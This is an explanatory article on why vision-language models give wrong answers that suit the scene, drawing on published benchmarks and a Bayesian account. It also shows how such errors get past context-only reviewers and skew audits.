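# Contextually plausible wrong answers from vision-language models, and why they are harder to catch than random errors

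## What a contextually plausible error is

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and some text, usually a question, and answers in text. People use these models for tasks such as describing photographs and reading signs. A contextually plausible error is a wrong answer that names something that would suit the scene but is not what the image shows.

Suppose a photograph shows a city street with a refrigerator left against a wall for collection, and a user asks the model, "What is against the wall?" The correct answer is "refrigerator". If the model answers "giraffe", it has made a random error, meaning a wrong answer with no particular relation to the scene. If it answers "bicycle", the error is contextually plausible, because people often lean bicycles against street walls. The two answers are equally wrong, but a person who knew only that the photograph shows a street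 would reject "giraffe" and accept "bicycle". They might also question the correct answer, because a refrigerator is a stranger thing to find on a pavement than a bicycle.

### How the surroundings get into the answer

Developers of the large commercial models mostly do not publish their designs, but the openly documented models share a basic plan. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting component converts those lists into a form that a language model can process alongside the words of the question. The language model then produces its answer a word or part of a word at a time, assigning a probability to every candidate at each step. The patches that show the refrigerator affect the probabilities of "refrigerator" and "bicycle", but so do the pavement, the wall and the wording of the question.

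*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of object recognition in unexpected surroundings, puts this into notation for yes/no questions. Answering means estimating P(a | q, I), the probability of the answer *a* (yes or no) given the question *q* and the image *I*. The paper then splits the image into the region that holds the object and the context around it. The region provides visual evidence, which is what the object's pixels indicate about its identity. The context provides a scene expectation, usually called a contextual prior, which is how likely an object is given the surroundings alone. In the refrigerator photograph the two conflict, and when the visual evidence is weak, the scene expectation tends to determine the answer.

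The same two influences appear when a model has to name an object. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) took photographs of everyday scenes and digitally replaced one object in each, such as the laptop on an office desk, with others that suited the scene to different degrees. They then asked several models to name the object at the marked spot. Accuracy was about 0.8 on the untouched photographs, about 0.5 for replacements closely related to the scene and about 0.4 for the rest. Most of that drop cannot come from poor fit, since accuracy also fell for the replacements that fit well. Adding visual noise gave clearer evidence of the scene's influence. Noise over the surroundings made ill-fitting objects easier to name, and more noise helped more. With moderate noise over the object itself, the models were right about half the time when the original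 object was in place and almost never when it had been replaced. A model that relies on the scene will behave this way, because its expectations usually help it name objects but lead to contextually plausible errors when an object is out of place.

### Three forms of the error

The error takes a different form depending on what the user asks. The refrigerator photograph can produce all of them.

| Form | Question | Wrong answer |
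|---|---|---|
| Substitution: naming a present object as a different one | What is against the wall? | "Bicycle" |
| False affirmation: saying that an absent object is present | Is there a bicycle in the picture? | "Yes" |
| False denial: saying that a present object is absent | Is there a refrigerator in the picture? | "No" |

Li and colleagues report cases of false affirmation and false denial from OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. When shown a baseball field, GPT-5 said there was a sports ball when there was none. It correctly said the same picture had no car, so it was not just agreeing with whatever the question mentioned. When shown an office with a prominent train in it, GPT-5 recognized the computer mouse but said there was no train.

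Models differ in whether they more often deny unexpected objects that are present or affirm expected objects that are absent. The ORIC benchmark has 1,000 questions for each case. GPT-5 wrongly denied 29% of the present objects. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, denied 25% of the present objects and affirmed 15% of the absent ones. The older LLaVA-1.6 made the second error more often, denying 19% of the present objects and affirming 32% of the absent ones. The researchers selected these questions for their difficulty, so the results don't measure error rates in ordinary use.

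Yes/no questions also don't show what the model would call the object. A model that says the train isn't there might still name it correctly if asked what the object was, or it might call it a cabinet. This matters because most measurements in the field use yes/no questions, while many users ask for a name.

*EyeQ* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful count of substitutions. The team photographed people's eyes with a phone and had models list the objects reflected in the cornea. Two researchers checked all 433 wrong objects reported by Google's Gemini 3 Flash against the images. In 293 cases (68%), they could see a real object that the model had misnamed. In the other 140, they could find nothing that corresponded to the answer.

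The kitchen results closely resemble the constructed example. Gemini reported a "monitor" in 86% of the kitchen trials, typically where the image showed the bright interior of an open refrigerator or a lit window, and it reported a "desk" where there was a cutting board or countertop. In 62% of those trials it had also labelled the kitchen an office. The monitor fit this mistaken label, so a person who read only the description (an office, a desk, a monitor) would notice nothing wrong. The reflections were tiny and blurred, often no more than 300 pixels across, so the 68% can't be assumed to hold for clear photographs.

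The forms can also overlap. *VOPE* (2025) examines a case in which a model mentioned a bowl that was not in the picture. The model's attention weights, which indicate how much each part of the image feeds into each word, were concentrated on a different object, and the paper concludes that the model mistook that object for a bowl. A yes/no test would record a false affirmation here, although the error began as a substitution. Attention weights are only indirect evidence of what drove an answer, but the case is a reason not to treat the forms as separate faults.

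### Fitting the scene and resembling the object

A bicycle and a refrigerator are unrelated objects that look nothing alike, so when a model confuses them in a street scene, the street is the only link between them. Two breeds of terrier look similar in any setting, and a model can confuse them without relying on the background. This second kind of error occurs because the categories are closely related, and it needs a different explanation even when the wrong answer also fits the scene.

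*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* (2026) gives examples of both kinds. One model confused similar things, mistaking Diamond Head, a volcanic cone in Hawaii, for Mount Fuji, and mangosteens for passion fruit. The model also added broccoli and toast to descriptions of pictures that contained neither. The paper attributes such additions to co-occurrence, the tendency of certain things to appear together in the training data.

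The distinction affects scoring because the usual ways of giving credit for a near miss measure how closely two words are related, not whether the answer fits the scene. In *Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering*, Ren, Kiros and Zemel (2015) used Wu-Palmer similarity, which compares two words by their positions in a taxonomy. In its strict version, any pair below 0.9 scores zero, so "bicycle" and "giraffe" would both score zero as answers for the refrigerator in the street scene. The version without a threshold is so lenient that always giving the most common answer to each type of question scored 0.74, though it was right only 7% of the time.

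### Where it sits among hallucinations

Researchers call these errors hallucinations, but they use the word in more than one sense. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines hallucination broadly as generating text that is inaccurate or inconsistent with the image. Early work dealt with captions that mentioned absent objects, and later work added wrong attributes and wrong relations between objects. *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes the main line of research more narrowly, as the study of models that assert visual content the image does not contain. Denying that the refrigerator is there counts as a hallucination only in the broad sense, because a denial asserts no visual content.

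The finer classifications also don't separate errors that suit the scene from errors that don't, so a hallucination rate based on them doesn't show how many errors were of each kind. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes perceptual hallucinations, which are claims about content that is not in the image, from semantic ones, which misread content that is. "Bicycle" fits both categories, because the photograph contains no bicycle and the answer misreads a visible refrigerator. The detector in *Beyond Seeing* (2026) sorts hallucinations into objects, attributes and relationships, and would count both the bicycle and the giraffe as object hallucinations.

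A related fault is the mirage, a term that *Mirage Probes* credits to Asadi and colleagues, in which a model gives a confident and often correct answer to a question about an image it was never given. Another occurs when models read text. *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) tests models on 781 generated scenes in which a sign carries a deliberate misspelling, such as "dolphiin" beside a dolphin. The models frequently made the refrigerator error at the level of a single letter, transcribing the correct spelling instead of the letters on the sign, and they did so more often when the scene matched the word.

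### An early example

The pattern predates current models. In 2015, Ren and colleagues trained comparatively simple networks to give one-word answers to questions about photographs, and put ranked guesses online. For one question, "what is on the brown kitchen counter?", the correct answer was "bottle". The model's first guess was "lamp", at 10%, followed by "refrigerator" at 7%, with "computer", "laptop" and "oven" below 4% each. "Bottle" was not in the top ten. Refrigerators and ovens are common in kitchens but rarely sit on counters, so the guesses fit the room better than the question.

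The low probabilities in that example might have warned a user, but the same model sometimes gave a wrong answer a high probability. When it was asked what was wandering in a grassy field, it gave "cows" 82% and the correct answer, "bears", less than 3%. That mistake reflects both influences, since cows and bears are both large animals and people expect cows in a field.

A third case from the project is harder to interpret. Asked "What is sitting in a sink in the rest room?", two models that used the image answered "toilet", with probabilities of 0.77 and 0.90. The correct answer was "cat", which a model given only the question got right. The rest room setting may explain the error, but Ren and colleagues observed that their models sometimes just named the most salient object, which may be all that happened here if a toilet was in view. Plausibility can also come from the question itself.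 The question-only model answered 38% of the questions in their main dataset correctly, compared with 56% for a version of the same simple design that also used the image.

These systems were far weaker than today's, and their error rates are of no use for judging a current model.

### What a user has to find out

A person deciding how far to trust a model needs to know how often it makes contextually plausible errors and how many of them get past the checks in use.

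The first figure depends heavily on what people ask. In a small trial, Li and colleagues took 50 yes/no questions about objects that matched expectations. They kept the images and correct answers but changed the object in each question so that the answer one would expect was wrong. Four models, including GPT-5, had macro F1 scores between 96 and 100 on the original questions and around 60 on the altered ones, where guessing gives about 50. The sample is small, but the drop is very large. A model can score almost perfectly on a test if all the objects are where one would expect them.

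The second figure can get worse even as the total number of errors falls. When Lee and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt naming the scene, such as "The user is in a kitchen", the number of wrong objects Gemini gave fell from 433 to 210. In the kitchen trials, "monitor" fell from 86% to 2% and "desk" disappeared. The remaining errors there were objects such as "small appliance" and "microwave". A reviewer looking for objects that don't belong in a kitchen would have caught the monitors but had no reason to question the microwave.

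## Why models answer with what the scene suggests

A vision-language model gives a contextually plausible wrong answer when what is likely in the scene outweighs the evidence from the object's pixels. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, shows how this can happen even when the pixels strongly favour the correct answer.

### Weighing the scene against the pixels

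To apply the rule to the refrigerator in the street, take each object that might be standing against the wall and multiply two numbers. One is the scene expectation, P(object | scene), which is how often an object at that spot in such a street would be of this kind. The other is the pixel likelihood, P(pixels | object), which is how readily an object of this kind would produce the pixels in the photograph. The candidate with the largest product is the most probable:

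P(object | pixels, scene) ∝ P(object | scene) × P(pixels | object)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The full rule divides every product by the same total so that the probabilities add up to one, which doesn't change their order. The short form assumes that a refrigerator looks much the same in any street.

The table uses invented figures for two versions of the photograph, one dim and one clear.

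| View | Candidate | Scene expectation | Pixel likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | Bicycle | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.0060 |
| Dim | Refrigerator | 0.005 | 0.60 | 0.0030 |
| Clear | Bicycle | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.0006 |
| Clear | Refrigerator | 0.005 | 0.60 | 0.0030 |

In the dim photograph, the pixels match a refrigerator 30 times better than a bicycle, but a bicycle is 60 times more likely to be on a street, so the bicycle is the more probable answer by 2 to 1. In the clear photograph, the pixels match a bicycle much less well. The refrigerator is now the better match by 300 to 1, which makes it the more probable answer by 5 to 1. Given the same expectations about the street, the refrigerator is the more probable answer only when the pixels match it more than 60 times better than a bicycle.

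The same arithmetic explains why "giraffe" is a rare mistake. If a giraffe matches the dim pixels as well as a bicycle does but has a scene expectation of 0.0001, its product is 3,000 times smaller than the bicycle's. Poor visual evidence therefore leads mostly to wrong answers that suit the scene.

The formula is useful because it predicts that the surroundings should matter most when the object is hard to see. It describes only the behaviour of a vision-language model, which doesn't look up two numbers for each candidate and multiply them.

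Some of these mistakes are reasonable and others are avoidable. If the figures in the table are accurate, a dim shape like this one is a bicycle twice as often as a refrigerator, so "bicycle" is the best guess even though it is wrong here. The mistake is less reasonable if the model's expectations don't match the photographs people submit. For example, a crew that collects bulky waste will photograph many more refrigerators on pavements than the general public does. The mistake is also less reasonable if the object is clear in the image and the model doesn't use that information.

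### When the surroundings help

People also use context to identify objects. Merlo (2024), in *Cognitive and Human-Inspired Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Scene Understanding*, reproduces a well-known example from vision research where the same ambiguous object looks like a hairdryer in one setting and a drill in another. Most objects are usually where they belong, so a viewer who uses the setting to identify an ambiguous one will usually be right.

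Models can benefit in the same way, though not all do. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) had two open models choose an object's name from eight options. The models saw each object once in its original photograph and once with everything else painted grey. InternVL3.5-14B was right 76% of the time with the object alone and 91% with the surroundings. LLaVA-1.5-13B did worse with the surroundings, dropping from 71% to 62%, which the researchers attributed to distracting or conflicting information in the background.

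The seven wrong options in this test named objects typical of other kinds of scene, so a model that recognized a kitchen could often choose the kitchen object without examining it. InternVL's gain is what one would expect if it did this. The gain doesn't show that the surroundings would help a model tell a microwave from a small oven, since both belong in a kitchen.

### Objects placed where they don't belong

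COOCo, a collection of altered photographs made by Merlo and colleagues, comes closest to testing the refrigerator case, because the models had to name the object instead of answering yes or no. The researchers began with 2,241 photographs without people or animals and used a classifier to label each scene. They then chose replacement objects of roughly the same real-world size as the originals. They measured how well each replacement fitted the scene by comparing the words for the object and the scene in ConceptNet Numberbatch, which represents related words as similar lists of numbers. One program erased the original object and another painted in the replacement. A vision-language model then checked that the new object was recognizable.

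The result was 12,823 altered images with replacements of high, medium or low fit, plus a control group of 1,848 in which the new object was of the same kind as the old one. The control group tested whether digital painting makes objects harder to name. The painting didn't, since models did slightly better on these images than on the untouched photographs.

The researchers gave six models the position of an object in a picture and told them to reply with only its name. They counted an answer as correct if CLIP, a model that compares texts and images, rated its meaning as close enough to the label. For a car, "SUV" counted as correct, but "truck" narrowly missed. They also added medium or high levels of random noise to the object, its surroundings or the whole picture.

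The table gives the percentage of correct names for one of the models, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, a very small open model for which the paper reports full figures.

| Object at the marked spot | No noise | High noise on surroundings only | Medium noise on whole picture | Medium noise on object only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7 | 84.7 | 47.4 | 44.3 |
| Replacement of the same kind | 85.5 | 83.6 | 58.2 | 52.1 |
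| Replacement, high fit | 51.8 | 49.0 | 24.2 | 15.4 |
| Replacement, medium fit | 38.3 | 36.7 | 15.2 | 9.9 |
| Replacement, low fit | 37.6 | 37.7 | 9.7 | 4.3 |

The most useful comparison is between the last two columns, where the object is equally noisy and only the clarity of the surroundings differs. Clear surroundings reduced accuracy by about 7% in relative terms for original objects, but by 56% for low-fit replacements, from 9.7 to 4.3. When the object was clear, hiding the surroundings had almost no effect on accuracy for low-fit replacements. This matches the Bayes calculation, which predicts that the scene will largely determine the answer when the object is hard to see but have little influence when an odd object is clearly visible.

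There is weaker evidence that the scene helps a model identify an object that belongs there when the model can't see it. With high noise on the object, LLaVA-OneVision named 22.8% of the original objects when the surroundings were clear and 20.0% when they were also noisy. For replacements of the same kind, accuracy was slightly lower with clear surroundings. The benefit for original objects was somewhat larger in Merlo's thesis, where an earlier set of models averaged 19.9% with clear surroundings and 15.1% with noisy ones.

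The effect of fit also appears in real photographs, so digital painting can't explain it. The researchers repeated the test on VISIONS, a set of 1,136 photographs in which another team had physically placed suitable and unsuitable objects in rooms. LLaVA-OneVision named 37.9% of the suitable objects and 22.7% of the unsuitable ones. With medium noise on the object, it named 7.3% and 0.6%.

In COOCo, noise over the surroundings also made ill-fitting objects easier to name on average, but this result is harder to interpret because the gain varied by model. In Merlo's thesis, two versions of xGen-MM improved by about 4 and 8 percentage points, while LLaVA-OneVision and KOSMOS-2 stayed level and Molmo got slightly worse.

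Covering the surroundings with noise hides the scene, but it also leaves the object as the only clear thing in the picture. This seems to have greatly helped Qwen2-VL, which Merlo left out of the averages because it did so badly. It named only 28% of the original objects in clean photographs but 71% when everything around them was noise. Those objects suited their scenes, so misleading scenes can't have caused its errors on the clean photographs. The model was probably failing to find the marked spot and naming something else in the picture.

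A model can also make a contextually plausible error when it attends to the wrong part of the image. Suppose a refrigerator stands against a wall on a street, with a bicycle next to it. If a user asks what is against the wall and the model names the bicycle, the answer suits the street because the bicycle is really there. The model's expectations about streets may have played no part.

### How well the wrong names suited the scene

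COOCo reports the average similarity between the model's answer and the scene label, again measured with CLIP, but not how many wrong names fit the scene. The thesis gives these averages separately for right and wrong answers.

| Object at the marked spot | Correct names, no noise | Wrong names, no noise | Wrong names, medium noise on object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.843 | 0.829 | 0.826 |
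| Medium fit | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.830 |
| Low fit | 0.780 | 0.813 | 0.828 |

The correct names of the original objects, which fit the scene well, scored 0.843, and the correct names of the low-fit replacements scored 0.780. When models misnamed a clearly visible low-fit object, the wrong name scored 0.813 on average, slightly more than halfway from the lower score to the higher one. So the wrong names tended to fit the scene better than the correct ones, but the object still had some influence on them. A model that misnames a ham on an office desk might say "bread", which is also a food and suits an office no better than ham does.

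When noise over the object made it hard for the models to see, what the object was no longer made a measurable difference to how well their wrong answers fitted the scene. Those answers scored between 0.826 and 0.830.

These averages can't be turned into a percentage of plausible errors. An average of 0.813 could come from many moderately suitable names or from a mix of very suitable and very unsuitable ones. CLIP also gives fairly high scores to almost any pair of words here, so the values are all close together. The count of misnamed reflections in EyeQ is still the better guide to how often an error was a substitution, although it comes from tiny, blurred images.

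Attention weights in LLaVA-OneVision suggest that overlooking the object doesn't fully explain why the model misnames it. Merlo and colleagues measured how much attention the model gave to the object relative to its surroundings while producing the name. It gave more to objects that fitted the scene badly, even when it misnamed them. The researchers suggest that the model may detect that an object is out of place without being able to identify it. Correct answers came with more attention to the object, mainly in the middle layers, so attention seems to be helpful but not sufficient. Among correct answers, attention was lowest for objects that fitted fairly well, and higher for those that fitted very well or very badly.

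### The scene that a single object suggests

Scene expectations can affect an answer only if the model can identify, at least roughly, what kind of scene the image shows. It can do this from the background or from the object itself. Besides asking their two models to name the object, Vilas and colleagues asked them to identify the scene when only one object was visible. The 2,392 objects came from photographs of eight kinds of place, such as kitchens, bedrooms, forests and coasts.

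LLaVA chose the right scene 59% of the time and InternVL 53%, where guessing would give 12.5%. Many of the wrong choices were reasonable. For example, a chair might belong in a bedroom or a living room. When the researchers accepted any scene in which that kind of object appeared in their collection, both models scored about 85%. LLaVA scored 94% and InternVL 85% on whether the scene was indoors or outdoors.

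Both models did better with objects that are common in a scene and rare elsewhere. The researchers calculated these frequencies from a large set of labelled photographs. One of them, P(object | scene), is the scene expectation in Bayes' rule. The models have evidently learned associations that reflect how often things appear together. A model would need this information to expect bicycles on a street, though this experiment tested the opposite inference, from the object to the scene.

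A model can choose the right scene even when it misidentifies the object. When LLaVA chose the wrong name for the object, it still chose the right scene 42% of the time, and InternVL did so 31% of the time. A partly recognized object can therefore contribute to the model's expectation of the scene, which may then affect how the model names the object. InternVL's object and scene answers were also fairly consistent. Across all trials, whether its answers were right or wrong, it chose a scene where its chosen object could be found 84% of the time, compared with 62% for LLaVA. Consistent mistakes resemble the case in which Gemini called a kitchen an office and reported a monitor in it.

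To find where in the network this information is, the team examined the lists of numbers that represent the image patches at each layer. They converted these lists into scores for words, using the same step the model uses to choose the words of its answer. They tested whether a high score for the correct scene, such as "kitchen", predicted a correct answer. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

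The scene word was already somewhat predictive at the first layer, with an AUROC of 0.67 for LLaVA and 0.63 for InternVL. Its AUROC peaked in the middle and later layers, at about 0.81 and 0.79. For the distinction between indoors and outdoors, InternVL's AUROC started near chance and reached 0.85 around layers 25 to 28. LLaVA's stayed below 0.5 until the last few layers, even though LLaVA was better at this question. LLaVA must reach the answer in some way that this method doesn't detect.

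So the image patches contain information about the specific scene from the start, early enough to affect how the model processes the object. This doesn't establish that the information affects the name the model gives the object, because the researchers didn't alter it inside the network and check whether the answer changed.

They did find that the surroundings alter the model's representation of the object. They compared the numbers representing the object's patches with and without the background, on a scale where 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The average was 0.57 for LLaVA and 0.68 for InternVL. The object's representation therefore contains traces of the scene, although the two terms of the formula might suggest that scene expectation and visual evidence are stored separately. The models tended to correctly identify objects whose representations changed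 less.

### Knowledge about the object itself

Scene expectations are about which objects are likely to appear in a place. Models also learn facts about the objects themselves, such as that a chicken has two legs, and these can cause similar mistakes. Suppose the refrigerator in the street had five doors. If a model identified it correctly but said it had two doors, the error would come from what the model had learned about refrigerators rather than from the street scene.

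Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* with altered pictures of familiar subjects. They added a leg to animals and a stripe to the Adidas logo, removed pieces from chessboards, and added or removed rows on game boards. They then asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", of five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five scored 100% on the unaltered pictures.

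On the altered pictures, the models' average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers would have been right for the normal version. Accuracy on the animal pictures was about 2%. The overall average includes yes/no questions about optical illusions, which the models got right about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy on the six tasks that involved only counting averaged 11.4%. The researchers saw similar behaviour in two newer models, GPT-5 and Grok-4.

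Weak image encoding doesn't seem to be the main reason. A simple classifier trained on the output of image encoders could determine the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy, so the output contained the information and the rest of the system had failed to use it. Outsiders can't inspect the encoders of the commercial models, so this result presumably comes from open ones. If it holds more widely, many of these mistakes are avoidable, because the visual evidence is good and the model answers from expectation anyway.

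Removing the background raised average accuracy by 21.09 percentage points, to 38.14%. The share of answers that matched the normal version fell from 75.70% to 35.12%, so the share of other wrong answers must have grown from about 7% to 27%. Roughly half of the lost matches were replaced by correct answers, and the other half by less predictable mistakes.

This result is only partly about scenes. In the logo pictures, the background included the shoe or car that carried the logo, which is a strong clue to the brand. The researchers redrew some of the drawn images so that they no longer resembled the originals, which removed familiarity along with the background. Cropping a photograph can also make the relevant part easier to see. The gain shows that models depend on what surrounds the altered part, but not how much of that dependence comes from expectations about a place.

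One task in the benchmark comes closer to isolating the effect of surroundings. The researchers invented grids in which the number of shapes per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. No model could have learned about these grids from the internet, so the expectation about that cell came entirely from the rest of the image, as it does when a street leads a model to expect a bicycle. The models counted the shapes in that cell correctly 22% of the time and gave the number that fit the pattern 43% of the time.

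*VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates several explanations for such mistakes by giving models a series of tests. In one example, a picture shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. The model must first show that it knows the real statue holds a torch and that it can recognize the statue in the altered picture. It then sees the picture with a sentence saying that the statue has a sword, and must accept this. Only a model that passes all these tests goes on to the last one, where it must judge from the picture alone whether the statue is holding a sword or a torch. Failing this last test suggests that the model can accept the strange fact when it reads it but doesn't take it from the image. Lee, Kim and colleagues found that every model they tested except GPT-4o relied too heavily on prior knowledge.

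However, the recognition test checks whether the model can see the statue and whether it wrongly reports an unrelated object such as an umbrella, but not whether it can see the sword. A model that sees small details poorly could pass this test and then fail the final one for that reason alone.

The two benchmarks also give conflicting results on model size. Lee and colleagues found that systems with larger language models relied less on prior knowledge, but Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected answer about 1.26 times as often as smaller ones. The conflict may come from the difference in tasks, since a sword in place of a torch is easier to notice than a fourth stripe on a shoe. For now there is no good reason to assume that a larger model will be less prone to these errors.

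### Rewards for guessing

Expectations explain why a model answers "bicycle" rather than "refrigerator" when shown a dim photograph, but not why it answers at all instead of saying that it can't tell. A common explanation is that developers train and test models with scoring rules that reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about language models.

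Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing. If the bicycle and the refrigerator are the only candidates, the probability that the dim photograph shows the bicycle is two thirds, so answering "bicycle" earns 0.67 points on average and abstaining earns zero. Even an answer with a 1% chance of being right would score better on average than abstaining. A model trained or selected to do well under this rule will learn to give its best guess, and when the visual evidence is poor, the best guess is usually the one that suits the scene.

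A penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining the better choice only if it is large enough. With a one-point penalty, answering "bicycle" still earns 0.33 points on average. With a three-point penalty, the average is −0.33, so the model scores higher by abstaining.

The image experiments by Merlo, Vilas, Vo and their colleagues can't test this claim, because they didn't let the models abstain. COOCo told models to give only an object's name, Vilas and colleagues offered a fixed list of options, and Vo and colleagues required a number or a yes or no. The scoring in these experiments therefore also gave no credit for admitting doubt. A direct test would train otherwise identical vision-language models under different scoring rules and compare their answers about out-of-place objects.

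Some indirect evidence suggests that training affects how much models rely on prior knowledge. VLind-Bench found that models relied on it less after training on human feedback with methods designed to reduce hallucinations. Vo and colleagues found that two models trained specifically to count, Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, averaged 36% accuracy on the altered pictures and gave the expected answer less than half as often as the five main models. Neither finding concerns abstention, so they are consistent with the guessing argument but don't confirm it.

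The argument also does not cover mistakes that a model makes with confidence. A penalty encourages a model to abstain only when it assigns a substantial probability to being wrong. In tests by Vo and colleagues, o3, a reasoning model, answered 36% of the questions without any intermediate reasoning, which the researchers interpret as overconfidence in what it already knew. Asking models to double-check their answers, or to rely only on the image, improved accuracy only slightly. If a model is almost certain that the chicken in an image has two legs, it will answer "two" under any reasonable scoring rule, even when the image clearly shows a third.

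## Why these errors pass checks that stop random ones

A reviewer who checks a model's answer only against context judges whether it makes sense for the scene, the question or any accompanying text, without going back to the image. For the refrigerator in the street, this reviewer would reject "giraffe" but accept "bicycle". To find out that the object is a refrigerator, the reviewer has to check the answer against the image.

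### The limits of a check against context

A stricter context check doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier Bayes calculation, the scene expectation was 0.30 for a bicycle, 0.005 for a refrigerator and 0.0001 for a giraffe. Suppose a program rejects every answer below a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.001 rejects the giraffe and accepts the other two. A cut-off of 0.01 also rejects the refrigerator, which is the correct answer, but still accepts the bicycle. No cut-off can accept the refrigerator and reject the bicycle, because a bicycle is more likely on a street.

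The same applies to yes/no questions. "Yes, there is a bicycle" and "No, there is no refrigerator" both sound right for a street, so a check against context passes them even when they are wrong.

Checking whether an answer fits the context relies on the same expectation that caused the error, so a second reviewer, whether a person or another model, adds little protection if they see only the text. The first model's confidence score may reflect that expectation too. A model that uses the scene well also rarely gives out-of-place answers such as "giraffe", so a check against context catches few of its errors.

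Checking the answer against the image can also fail. If the photograph is dim, a reviewer who is used to seeing bicycles on streets may mistake the object for a bicycle, as the model did, and would need a clearer picture to find the mistake. The check is most useful when the object is easy to see but the model has answered based on what usually appears in such scenes.

Checking an answer against the image also takes more work than reading it, which takes only a few seconds. The checker has to open the image, find the object and look at it closely. People may therefore cut the check short even when the image is in front of them. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers 15 seconds to find the wrong word in a short description of a photograph. For one picture, only one of five volunteers noticed that the boat wasn't made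 of wood. The median response time was 2.3 seconds, which is hardly enough to read the sentence and examine the boat.

Many reviewers save time by opening the image only when an answer seems odd. They will open it for the random error "giraffe" and for the correct answer "refrigerator", but not for the plausible error "bicycle".

### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose systems A and B each give 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. System A's errors are mostly random, and System B's are mostly plausible. The same reviewers check both systems, catching 90% of the random errors and 20% of the plausible ones, and they never reject a correct answer.

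| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors made | 80 | 20 |
| Plausible errors made | 20 | 80 |
| Random errors that survive review | 8 | 2 |
| Plausible errors that survive review | 16 | 64 |
| All surviving errors | 24 | 66 |
| Answers passed, right or wrong | 924 | 966 |
| Error rate among passed answers | 2.6% | 6.8% |

Both systems are 90% accurate before review, but System B's passed answers include more than two and a half times as many wrong ones. With this mix of errors, System B would need to be about 96% accurate, making only about 39 errors per 1,000 answers, for its passed answers to be as reliable as System A's.

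The catch rates could result from two checks. Reviewers first check every answer against context, which catches 87.5% of the random errors and none of the plausible ones. They then check a randomly chosen fifth of the answers against the image and catch every error in that sample. Four fifths of the plausible errors survive because nobody compares them with the image. Of the random errors, 12.5% pass the context check and four fifths of those are never compared with the image, so 10% survive.

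Under these assumptions, the best way to improve the review depends on the system. A perfect check against context would reduce System A's surviving errors from 24 to 16, but System B's only from 66 to 64. Checking two in five answers against the image, instead of one in five, would leave 18 errors for System A and about 50 for System B. Refining the plausibility rules would therefore help little with a system like B, which seldom makes the errors they catch.

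### How an audit can favour the worse system

Now suppose an auditor wants to estimate how many errors each system makes, and has only the reviewers' records, which show that they caught 76 errors from System A and 34 from System B. The auditor also knows that the reviewers caught 90% of the wrong answers in an earlier trial. The trial's organizers had copied those answers from unrelated photographs, so nearly all of them were random errors.

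If the auditor assumes that the 90% catch rate applies to every error, the estimate is the number caught divided by 0.9:

System A: 76 / 0.9 ≈ 84 errors

System B: 34 / 0.9 ≈ 38 errors

Each system actually made 100 errors. The auditor would conclude that about 8 errors remain among System A's passed answers and about 4 among System B's, when the true figures are 24 and 66. The auditor would therefore underestimate the remaining errors in both systems and recommend System B, which has more of them.

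The same mistake can make an update look like an improvement. If a developer changed a system so that its errors went from A's mix to B's, the number of errors caught would fall by more than half while the accuracy stayed the same. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a model with rewards for correct answers alone. It became more accurate, but people looking at the images caught 60% of the errors in its descriptions, down from 70% before the training.

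An auditor could instead sort the caught errors by kind and use a separate catch rate for each. For System A, this gives 72 / 0.9 = 80 random errors and 4 / 0.2 = 20 plausible ones, which is correct. However, the second estimate depends on only four caught errors. If the reviewers happened to catch six, it would rise from 20 to 30. The auditor would also need to know the 20% catch rate, which a trial with random errors can't provide.

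A more dependable method is to draw a random sample of the passed answers and check each one carefully against its image. In a sample of 500, the auditor should find about 13 errors from System A and 34 from System B. This requires no assumption about what the reviewers catch, but the images must be clear enough to show whether each answer is correct.

### Evidence for a difference in catch rates

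The 90% and 20% in the example are invented. Published experiments support the idea that plausible errors are harder to catch, but they don't show how large the difference is for a vision-language model's answers in ordinary use.

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a checker can often reject implausible wrong answers without using the image. It examined tests in which a model has to choose the correct caption for a photograph over a wrong one. Earlier researchers had generated the wrong captions by rule, which produced sentences such as "The grass is eating the horse." Hsieh and colleagues ran the captions, without the photographs, through a grammar checker and Vera, a model that estimates how plausible a statement is. On nine of ten tasks, choosing the caption with the higher score from one of these programs outperformed all 17 versions of CLIP, which does use the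 image.

The researchers then built a new test with more sensible wrong captions written by ChatGPT. People removed any that happened to be true of the photograph, and the researchers balanced the selection so that the scores from Vera and the grammar checker no longer helped identify the right answer. Both programs then scored about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. When the wrong caption mentioned a different object, the best version of CLIP still chose correctly 97% of the time, and people did so every time.

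The 50% follows from how the team selected the captions, so it isn't an estimate of how often a text-only check would fail in practice. Unlike "bicycle", the wrong captions may not suit the photograph at all, though they make sense as sentences. ChatGPT was told to make the scene as different as possible from the original, and in one caption it replaced two bears fighting in the water with a flock of ducks. A wrong object that belonged in the scene would probably be harder for CLIP to reject.

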